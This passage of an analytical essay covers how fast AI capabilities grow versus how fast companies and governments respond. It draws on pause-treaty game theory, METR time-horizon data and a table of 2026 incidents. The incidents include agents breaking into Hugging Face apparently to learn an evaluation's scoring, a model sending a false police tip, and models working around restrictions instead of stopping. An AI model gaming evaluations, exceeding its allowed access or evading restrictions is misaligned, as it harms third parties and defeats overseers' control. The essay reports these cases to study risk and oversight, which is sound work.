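These figures hold only if the first country to finish its takeoff ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI to protect everyone. If the follower's AI stays dangerous until the follower finishes its own takeoff, the risk is 99 percent in a race and 86 percent with the fixed shares.

An agreement to pause removes the fear of falling behind, but only if neither country can gain by cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and gets away with it, and 1 if they race. When a country catches the other cheating in time, they go back to racing. Cheating stops paying once the chance of being caught in time reaches

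(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) = 32 percent

Inspectors have to find a secret programme before the country running it overtakes the one that is still pausing. If the follower starts cheating when the pause begins, overtaking takes 12 months. But both countries keep adding computing power, so a programme that starts a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. As this time shrinks, inspectors need more resources to keep the chance of detection at 32 percent. On Gan's scale, monitoring reduces the value of pausing for each country by 0.86 at the start and by 1.80 after two years. Before that reduction, pausing is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so after month 18.9 both countries would rather race than pause with monitoring.

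Some terms of the agreement can move that date.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| A country needs one month to restart after finding a cheat | 14.8 |
| It needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
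| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never starts |

Equal safety research makes the pause safer, which gives both countries more to lose by ending it. Cheap monitoring may be possible. Rodriguez and Cox report that verification would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre under Plan A. IFP wants the government and industry to build a fully verifiable data centre, partly to find out what works.

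Takeoff speed hardly affects the result. When Gan refits the model to a 36-month takeoff, the date moves only from month 18.9 to 19.1. How similar the two countries are matters much more. If a follower six months behind had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start unless monitoring became cheaper.

Gan chose the payoffs behind the 18.9 months without evidence, so the figure is not a forecast for any real treaty. He also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is decisive, even though the leader in his example would still finish takeoff first. The result also depends on how dangerous a race would be. If a race carried the 80 percent risk from his scenario, a country that caught its rival cheating would at first rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. The agreement starts to work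 as safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, but it holds only from about month 6 to month 10. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent, racing would be less frightening and the agreement would collapse almost at once at the same monitoring cost, so someone who is optimistic about AI risk has less reason to expect a pause.

Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, nearly twice as long as the best case in the table. Gan suggests that a long agreement could require faster detection as time goes on, or schedule an earlier restart. The AI Futures Project warns that if a long pause fails, the computing power built up in the meantime could produce a very fast takeoff. To address this risk, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

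### What would still work after a jump

To automate safety research, people need an AI that is good enough to do useful research but too weak to take over. A fast, continuous takeoff passes through that stage, though perhaps only for a few weeks. A sudden jump in capabilities may skip it, and then the only AI that can do the research is the new system, which people don't yet know whether to trust.

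Rules triggered by test results also depend on continuous progress, because a single training run could otherwise take AI past both the rule's threshold and the dangerous level before anyone tested it. Requiring approval before each run could still prevent this, but only if the people granting approval refused runs whose results they couldn't predict, without having seen a dangerous system.

Pacing still works against a jump if it is already in force and covers whatever would cause the jump. The nine-month rule could stop a rapid series of improvements made by AI, but it would not stop human researchers with a powerful new idea. Limits on computing power might not stop them either, if the idea needed little computing power. In a fast, continuous takeoff, governments could tighten the rules as the danger grew, provided they had prepared the rules beforehand.

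Acting on forecasts is the only one of these approaches that needs neither weaker systems to learn from nor time during the takeoff. In the worked model, an extra year of research before the takeoff lowered the risk even from an instant jump, provided the results still worked on the new system.

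## Evidence on how quickly people respond to AI danger

People can respond to a warning in time only if the response takes less time than the danger takes to arrive. When Rohin Shah and the others made their forecasts, they had to guess both durations. By the end of 2026, METR had measured how fast AI was improving, and enough incidents with known dates had occurred to show how long companies and governments take to act.

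### The doubling time

METR rates AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

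To get these numbers, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI works alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, so the fair comparison is with a new hire who knows nothing about the project.

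The doubling time is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but an error in the human times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

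The longest tasks are the weakest part of the data. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes how this affects a forecast. In January Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra decided the guess had been much too low. The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to the original guess, although it comes from different tasks.

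Models have improved less at work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, which makes it easy to train models. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google measured on internal work. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

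This could mean that people have longer to respond than one would expect from the 3.6-month figure. But breaking into a computer system also has a checkable result, so some dangerous abilities may be improving at the fast rate. Designing evaluations is safety work, so if AI remains poor at it while quickly getting better at programming, capabilities research will speed up more than safety research, contrary to what Shah expects.

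### Faster progress inside one company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about eleven weeks of access to the company's data and staff. METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main evidence METR could publish is an index that Anthropic computes from its models' benchmark scores. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other calculation methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgment of a twofold increase is similarly uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

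METR thinks help from AI may account for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but it had no decisive evidence that AI was responsible, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. AI systems had not yet carried out any major training task independently. The index may also exaggerate the change if Anthropic tuned its models to the benchmarks, or if its earlier progress was unusually slow. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

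Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress would require research labour to increase roughly tenfold, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain. Capability comes from better algorithms and more training computation, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better algorithms in turn need both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, labour must increase by the square of two or three, which is four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff gave informal estimates as high as 12 times, but METR gave these little weight because the staff had not thought about them for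 long.

Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Tom Davidson (2026) draws a more careful conclusion in *Updates from METR report*. He now expects AI to fully automate its own development much sooner than he did before. But he has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of a self-sustaining explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold progress back. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he doubts that people could handle that. For example, if time horizons doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, five doublings would take nine months instead of 18.

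### Has progress been continuous?

The doubling time doesn't show whether progress came in jumps. The most likely jump so far is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because it was so much better at hacking than earlier models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after. Once the company's unreleased models are included, the faster pace continues after the jump. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, thinks the scores jumped at Mythos and then climbed about 1.6 times as steeply as before. With so few models and such wide error bars, it is hard to tell whether the pace simply increased or whether there was also a jump.

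If there was a jump, it was small by the standards of this debate. Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws. Katja Grace measures a discontinuity by the years of normal progress it skips, which makes this one just over half a year, in a single area of skill. Shah feared a far larger and more general jump.

A large increase in time horizon does not always mean a large increase in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The record up to late 2026 is consistent with a fast, mostly continuous takeoff.

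### From warning to action

The table converts each lag into growth in time horizons, assuming they double every 3.6 months. Each lag starts on the first date somebody could have recognised the problem.

| Warning | Action | Lag | Growth in time horizons during the lag | Did the action address the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026: OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | By October, OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation of its strongest models | About 3 months | 1.8 times | Partly: it may catch misbehaviour sooner, but agents may still want to misbehave |
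| July 2026: Claude sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic finds and reports it, and by 9 October has suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations | 2 months to find and report | 1.5 times | No: it removes an opportunity |
| 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 | 12 June: the US government forces Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models | 3 days | Almost none | No: it cuts off access |
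| 15 July 2026: Anthropic's models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research | 10 November: Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress | Nearly 4 months | 2.1 times | No: it acknowledges the problem |
| July 2026: the Hugging Face break-in again | 29 September: White House accord, with auditors due by 31 December and standards by 31 January 2027 | 2 months to sign, about 6½ to the standards | 1.6 times, then 3.5 times | Not yet: auditors might find causes |
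| April 2021: the European Commission proposes rules for high-risk AI | Duties begin in December 2027 and August 2028 | More than 6½ years | 22 times during the latest 16-month postponement alone | Not yet |

OpenAI responded to the break-in fairly quickly for a company that had to change how it supervises its own research. In its August investigation, METR concluded that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the evaluation was scored. Better monitoring doesn't remove that motive. It is also unclear how much of the improvement in monitoring was due to the break-in. Two outside researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and reported gaps in October. One gap was that, when they began, OpenAI did not monitor reinforcement learning at all, the process in which models learn by trial and error. California sued OpenAI over the break-in in November,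 four months after it happened. A successful suit would make such incidents more expensive for every developer.

In the police case, most of the response time went to noticing the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a website about unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. The tip did little harm because the police system marked it as spam. Shah's argument relies on small failures like this one, but nobody could learn from it until it was found. Anthropic reported that in most of its similar cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, a tendency that cutting off internet access doesn't remove.

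The export-control order shows that a government can act within days when it already has the legal power and only has to stop something. The models were available again on 1 July, 19 days later. Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order of the same month disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials should be able to use such a power faster the second time, but it only gives people more time to find a remedy.

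Outsiders gave an early warning about Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's risk report for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and a few days later that it had done so. If METR had the same threshold in mind, the acknowledgement came up to four months late. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models, so it was at least willing to act on a forecast.

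The White House accord is voluntary, and there is no evidence that the break-in caused it. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that. These deadlines are short for a government, but they only cover setting up the protections, and nobody yet knows whether those will work.

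The EU delayed some protections as AI improved. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude pictures of people, with effect from 2 December. European lawmakers could therefore act within months on a harm that was easy to picture, while giving companies more time on the harder and more general one.

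In the earlier example, where the danger came five doublings after the warning, people had 18 months to respond at the present pace. The companies' lags of two to four months fit easily within that time, as does the timetable of the White House accord. If doublings came monthly, people would have only five months. Companies might still be in time, but the accord's standards would be late. This comparison makes responses look faster than they were, because most of the table measures the time to some action, while the response lag ends only when protection works. The table also omits incidents that nobody has noticed, which have the longest lags. On the other hand, a company may act weeks before it says so in public, so some lags may be shorter than they appear.

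### Has safety effort risen?

Spending on AI is better documented than spending on AI safety. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The plans Fortune reported in October 2026 total as much as $740 billion for 2026, about 80 percent more than in 2025.

AI companies do not routinely publish what they spend on safety, or what share of their computing power it gets. Gan's 5 percent is an assumption. The nearest thing to a measurement is Stephen McAleese's estimate, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, which is growth of about 40 percent a year. About 600 of them worked on technical research. If each of the 1,100 cost $500,000 a year, an invented but generous figure, the total would be $550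 million. The four companies' capital spending is over 700 times that.

The comparison is crude because most of the capital spending pays for computers that serve customers, and the count leaves out much of the security and testing work that companies do as ordinary business. Effort may also have risen sharply since the count, given how much happened in 2026. Still, judging by these figures, safety work seems to have been growing more slowly than the industry around it, so its share was probably falling before this year's warnings.

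AI companies' promises are a poor guide to their safety effort. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team had never received it, and OpenAI broke up the team that year. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Amodei called for slower progress in September while METR was collecting data that showed his company, Anthropic, had sped up. Amodei may be sincere, but forecasters should count concern about AI danger separately from restraint.

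Outside scrutiny has improved, though from a low level. METR called the access Anthropic gave it unprecedented, and its investigation changed what people outside the company believed. Cotra considers the subject of the investigation the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, yet the work took the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, or just over half a person-year. Scrutiny on this scale costs so little that lack of money can hardly be the main limit. Access, skilled people and the right to publish are more likely limits.

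### Are warnings still visible?

The evidence of lasting acceleration came from Anthropic's unreleased models, and METR could publish it only because the company allowed it to. Anyone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that there had been a single jump in the spring. Even people close to the subject underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 percent this year.

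The gap between public and internal models may be widening. Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release these models. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop.

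Endogenous effort relies on warnings like this, and the people nearest to the danger have evidently recognised this one. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back. But staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse and from faults in released models, but it would also hide those faults from users, academics and most officials. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

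Measurements of AI progress also lag behind it. In May 2026 METR added a note to its chart that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few tasks that long. It did not publish results from harder tasks until November. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months during that period, they grew by a factor of about 3.5 while the best-known measure of AI progress could not properly distinguish the leading models. METR also takes at least one or two weeks to test a model, and it skips some models. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

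The number of public warnings is becoming a less reliable sign of danger. Governments don't always provide better evidence. In November, The Information reported that the US administration was refusing to disclose information about its framework for testing AI models before release.

### Covid-19

The early Covid-19 pandemic is the best recent example of a danger that grew continuously and very fast. Infections rose only somewhat from one day to the next, so no one could blame their lack of preparation on a sudden jump.

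In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (May 2020), DeepMind alignment researcher Victoria Krakovna wrote that people expect a slow takeoff to let them learn from earlier, milder problems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the danger is serious. Institutions had all three opportunities in the pandemic, and most wasted them. Governments had learned from SARS, a related disease, but the new virus also spread through people without symptoms, so those lessons only partly applied. Western countries had at least a month's warning from China, but most did not use it to stockpile protective equipment or expand testing. Many people still called the virus overblown in March, so anyone who wanted to act in time had to do so before there was a consensus and risk looking foolish.

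Her first lesson bears on whether fixes for weak AI systems will work on stronger ones, and the other two bear on the response lag. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and Britain locked down 53 days later, on 23 March. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told British MPs that infections had been doubling every three to four days before the lockdown. At that rate, infections would double about fifteen times in 53 days. Ferguson also said that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the deaths.

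Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Britain became the first Western country to approve a Covid vaccine, Pfizer and BioNTech's, in December. Trials and manufacturing took nearly all of the eleven months in between, even with enormous funding and political will. AI that could design remedies instantly would have saved very little of that time, and it may likewise save little time on safety methods that people have to test before they trust them.

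The comparison with Covid is too pessimistic about AI in one way. AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, so they would go through only about half a doubling during a 53-day delay, and a government as slow as Britain's in 2020 could still keep up with AI at its present pace. Governments also did things in spring 2020 that had seemed politically impossible in February. If an AI disaster frightened people as much, the response might be equally drastic, although Toby Ord observed that the unity over Covid lasted only a few months.

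In other ways the comparison with Covid is too optimistic. Covid deaths appeared in official figures every day and rose with the danger, whereas AI could become far more dangerous before it harms many people. No large company made money from spreading the virus. A late lockdown still shrank the epidemic, because infections fall once people stop meeting, but a pause in AI development would leave existing systems as capable as they were. Britain's mistake was terrible, but its government and public were still able to correct it a few weeks later, which might not be possible after a mistake with AI.
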